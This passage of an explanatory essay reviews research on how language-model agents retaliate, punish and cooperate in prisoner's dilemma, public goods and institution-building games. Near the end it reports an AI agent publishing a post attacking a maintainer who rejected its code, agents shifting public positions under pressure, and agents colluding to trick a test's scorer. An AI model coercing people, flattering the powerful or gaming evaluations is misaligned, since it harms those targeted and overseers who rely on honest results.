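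Striking back earned GPT-4 more in that round than cooperating would have, as cheating always does in a prisoner's dilemma, so it need not have been vengeful. The game also had a known end, which makes cheating in every round an equilibrium. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would cheat only once, it cheated in every round, including the first, when it had nothing to avenge. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in the third round. Allowing for mistakes could also have ended the feud between the Aldis and the Brunis.

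*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments in which language models played the prisoner's dilemma against each other and against simple programs. The models made nearly 32,000 moves. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and strategies that scored well received more places in the next phase. The table shows how often three models cooperated again right after an opponent had exploited them.

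| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending each round | 15.5% | 3.4% | did not play |
| 25% chance | 18.5% | 1.7% | did not play |
| 75% chance | 16.7% | 0% | did not play |
| 10% chance, random player added in each phase | 23.4% | 11.0% | did not play |
| 10% chance, mostly language models | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

Each tournament ran only once, and the 16.7 percent figure comes from a handful of cases. Still, Gemini was consistently much less forgiving than the other models.

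A 10 percent chance that the match ends after each round works like a discount factor of 0.9. In the herding example, revenge becomes more worthwhile as the future matters more. Gemini forgave less as the future mattered less, so its behavior looks more like protecting its score than investing in deterrence, because restoring cooperation is worth little in a match that is likely to end soon.

In the tournament, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim 0. One of the programs opens by cheating and then copies its opponent's last move. If the match has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, a victim that forgives this program and keeps cooperating earns about 30 points on average over the rest of the match, compared with 14 if it cheats from then on. If the chance is 75 percent, forgiving earns 4 points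 and cheating 5.3. Refusing to forgive can lose a victim many points in a long match, although a victim doesn't know at first what kind of opponent it faces.

None of this could be honor-like, because each agent saw only its own history with its current opponent. Punishing one opponent for cheating therefore could not deter later opponents.

Some models hardly react to being cheated. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small models in 30-round matches against programs that were either generous or extortionate. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were on average 49 percentage points less likely to cooperate after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. The other two, trained mainly to follow instructions, showed no such drop on average. One of them, Llama 3.1, was 28 points more likely to cooperate after being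 exploited, which would make it easy to exploit repeatedly.

### Paying to punish

Withdrawing cooperation often benefits the agent that does it, so testing for costly revenge requires a different game. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), each participant watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could then spend up to 9 of its own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The game was anonymous and lasted one round, so nobody could gain a reputation by punishing.

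Liu and colleagues compared 4,068 agents, built on four language models, with 1,017 people. All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for OpenAI's o3-mini as for people, and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal, but the models punished a 16–14 split about as readily as a 20–10 split. The models were also less sensitive to the cost of punishing, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing was more expensive.

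The agents in this experiment were bystanders enforcing fairness, so they were not taking revenge. But the results show that language models may punish at a loss to themselves even without an audience. An agent that takes revenge in public at a loss to itself may therefore not be doing so for its reputation, and researchers would have to test what it does in private.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) examined whether victims take revenge. Groups of four agents, built on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player decides how many of 20 tokens to put in a shared pot that benefits everyone, including players who contribute nothing. In one version, players could then pay 1 token to take 3 from another player.

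If agents took revenge, those that lost more tokens to punishment in one round should have punished more in the next. Teo found almost no relationship (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12), but players didn't know who had punished them, so a victim couldn't tell whom to retaliate against. In two of the sizes, agents punished the most generous contributors, which is hard to explain as enforcement. Revenge is also an unlikely explanation, because they did this even in the first round, before anyone had punished them.

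Other studies instruct agents to punish. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), for example, gave some agents a strategy of punishing both cheats and those who failed to punish cheats. This resembles the society of revenge in Broadstreet's account. The agents followed these instructions reliably, but when the researchers let the model decide how severe the punishments should be, cheats took over by the second iteration. The experiment shows that agents can follow such a code, but not that they would adopt one themselves.

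### Does an audience change what agents do?

Jung and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of an audience. In one-round games, they told agents either that future opponents would see their choice or that it was anonymous. Reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when told their choice would be seen, and the other models 3.9 points more often.

This suggests that some agents respond to an audience, but they were protecting a reputation based on cooperation. An agent's public score rose by 1 when it cooperated and fell by 1 when it cheated, whatever its opponent had done before. Refusing to cooperate with a known cheat therefore damaged an agent's reputation as much as cheating an honest player, so the rule penalized the retaliation on which a reputation for honor depends.

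*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) contrasts this kind of scoring with second-order norms, under which an agent's reputation also depends on the reputation of the player it dealt with. Such a norm could let an agent retaliate against a cheat without damaging its own reputation. An honor code also condemns a victim who does not retaliate.

In Otto's model, revenge lasts only if people think badly of those who don't take it. Language models may not be inclined to judge others that way. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) reports that current models are too forgiving as judges of reputation. Even when given moral background, the models were reluctant to endorse punishment when someone first failed to contribute. Under Otto's model, an agent judged this leniently would gain little from a reputation for revenge. But a judge who dislikes punishment might still see a passive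 victim as an easy target.

An audience can also make agents more accommodating. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compared agents' public statements in debates with what they wrote off the record. When another participant mattered to an agent's career or funding, the agent often moved toward that participant's position in public. Off the record, it sometimes said it had done so because of that pressure. The researchers created situations that encouraged agreement, so other situations might encourage defiance.

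These studies measure cooperation, judgment and speech, but not whether victims take revenge more often when others are watching. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) uses a public goods game in which researchers can adjust how visible punishments are, a feature that a test of this would need. But the game also has managers and elections, and it was designed to study how agents compete for power within a group.

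### Agents with and without an enforcer

Researchers have also varied how rules are enforced. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early example, bases a simulation on Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape violence by accepting a ruler. Each day, agents trying to survive could farm, trade, or fight over food and land.

In *MASS* (2026), a later simulation of how states form, agents spent about 23 percent of society's resources on conflict under anarchy and less than 10 percent once a government had emerged. The honor models predict a decline, but agents may fight to rob each other as well as to avenge a wrong, so a government that only stopped robbery could produce the same result.

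*Law in Silico* (2025) is closer to the worked condition because it varies how well the law works. A company and three laborers, all played by a DeepSeek model, lived in an isolated town where the legal system was absent, working or corrupt. Without effective enforcement, the company found it profitable to cut wages or spending on safety. The laborers' behavior depended strongly on how well they thought the law protected them. But the laborers dealt with a single employer, while a herder takes revenge on one thief partly to deter many others.

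In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. The table compares some of the models with people in a similar 2006 experiment.

| Players | Share who chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
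|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 70.5% | 0.88 |

Llama contributed about as much as people did, but it relied almost entirely on rewards, even though a token spent on a reward gave another player only 1 token and a token spent on punishment took away 3. Liu and colleagues' agents punished readily, perhaps because they could not reward anyone.

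Members of the group with sanctions had to do the punishing themselves, so choosing that group was not like choosing a court. Players' labels changed every round, so no agent could become known for punishing or cooperating. Most of the models played five times, but o3-mini at high effort played only once.

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) found a similar reluctance in *Internal vs. External*, where groups of six agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, proposed and voted on their own rules. In 30 runs, no group proposed that members pay to punish one another. Agents did suggest minimum contributions and a 5 percent penalty for falling short, which is closer to a fine than to revenge.

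The researchers also used an evolutionary search, a program that repeatedly varies sets of rules and keeps those that produce the best results. It found a rule to punish anyone who contributed too little. In a different game, where agents gathered resources and could attack or steal, it found the rule "Never attack unless attacked first". Conflict disappeared under the evolved rules, but some remained in groups that wrote their own.

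Selection can therefore give agents a rule of retaliation that they would not have proposed themselves. But this search selected rules by how well the whole group did, and every agent had to follow them. In most models of honor, by contrast, retaliation spreads because it benefits the individual.

Agents seem more willing to use central penalties. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could write rules that fined members for catching too many fish or exiled them. When fish were abundant, self-government made the whole community 22.5 percentage points more likely to survive. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to keep everyone alive.

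The best evidence that third parties affect how victims respond comes from *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), which tested 15 models. After members of its own team had betrayed it, an agent usually kept 8 or 9 of the 10 points it could share instead of giving them to another team. It also withdrew from teammates who weren't involved. For the model gpt-5.6-terra, later favoritism toward the team was 2.3 if nothing was done to repair the damage, 6.1 if the betrayers apologized, 6.9 if they returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the team publicly reprimanded them.

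Public condemnation by others affected this model more than compensation did. The worked condition treats authorities mainly as a source of compensation, so it may leave out part of what makes victims willing to cooperate again. But the experiment measured favoritism, so it can't show whether a reprimand would have prevented revenge.

### Imitation or incentives?

An agent that retaliates may be responding to incentives or only imitating the human texts it learned from. Researchers can test this by changing the game's payoffs and the wording of its description separately. An agent that responds to incentives should change its behavior when the payoffs change but not when only the wording does, while an agent that imitates should be more sensitive to the wording.

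Some agents respond to the structure of a game. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports on 320 games played by four models. War broke out in 65 percent of ordinary games, in 42.5 percent of games where agents could communicate, and in every game that agents knew would last exactly ten periods. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with a 75 percent chance of ending, Gemini cooperated only 2.2 percent of the time and took 16 of the 24 places. But GPT-4o mini cooperated 95.7 percent of the time under the same rules, and selection eliminated it.

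Prompt wording also affects how agents behave. Without changing any payoffs, Jung and colleagues reminded agents that the best move in one round might not produce the highest total score. The gap between how often Qwen3 cooperated with generous and with extortionate opponents then grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that both agents and people punished more when they had to report their emotions.

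*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that most models rejected more offers in the ultimatum game when the researchers induced sadness or disgust. In this game, a player can reject an unfair offer and leave both sides with nothing. Psychologists have reported the same effect in people, and the paper suggests the models may have learned it from descriptions of those experiments.

Teo tested the effect of wording by calling the same costly sanction a "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points". No label consistently raised or lowered contributions, so Teo attributes the slight fall in cooperation to the cost of the sanction. But the labels made a large difference within some model sizes. In the 14-billion-parameter version, contributions in the last round averaged 5.9 tokens with "points" and 10.7 with "punishment", a gap more than twice the fall that Teo was trying to explain.

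Teo also found that agents cooperated more when a game had no fixed end, but did not start cheating in a round they knew to be the last. This looks more like remembering a general rule about long games than working out the best move. Payne and Alloui-Cros disagree, arguing that random endings and unfamiliar opponents made memorized answers of little use in their tournaments. However, textbooks advise cooperating in long games, so an agent could follow that advice without calculating anything.

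A more informative test would use a game in which the textbook answer is wrong. Niranjani and colleagues did something similar by changing their public goods game so that contributing destroyed value. The evolved rules still required agents to contribute and to punish those who didn't, and they went from producing the best results to the worst. Groups that wrote their own rules could see the new payoffs and did better. This is some evidence that agents respond to incentives, but nobody has run the equivalent test for revenge, comparing games in which it gains points with games in which it loses them.

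### The coding agent and the maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent wrote a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that he closed the agent's proposed change because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to its post, which accused him of prejudice, according to Simon Willison's Weblog (2026).

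This went beyond simple reciprocity, since the agent could simply have stopped contributing to the project. It is less clear that the agent sacrificed anything for revenge. Writing a post takes an agent almost no effort, although this one might have lost its account or its chance of having code accepted later.

Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's summary that the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code. On this reading, the agent was coercing one person in an ongoing dispute, whereas revenge in the honor models is meant to influence what other people do later. Being public doesn't by itself make the post fit those models. It would fit if it had been meant to discourage other maintainers from rejecting the agent's code. It might have had that effect anyway, but none of these accounts shows that this was the aim.

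The agent may not have chosen the attack on its own, either. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that nobody could call it autonomous without seeing the prompt. The agent's operator later came forward, according to the title of a follow-up post by Shambaugh listed in the AI Incident Database. Shambaugh wrote that the attack used the language of oppression. That language is common in human quarrels online, so the agent may have been imitating them. A single incident can't settle this, because nobody can rerun it with different instructions or without an audience.

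By contrast, an investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents worked together for days to trick a test's scorer into accepting cheats. These agents were involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the investigation.
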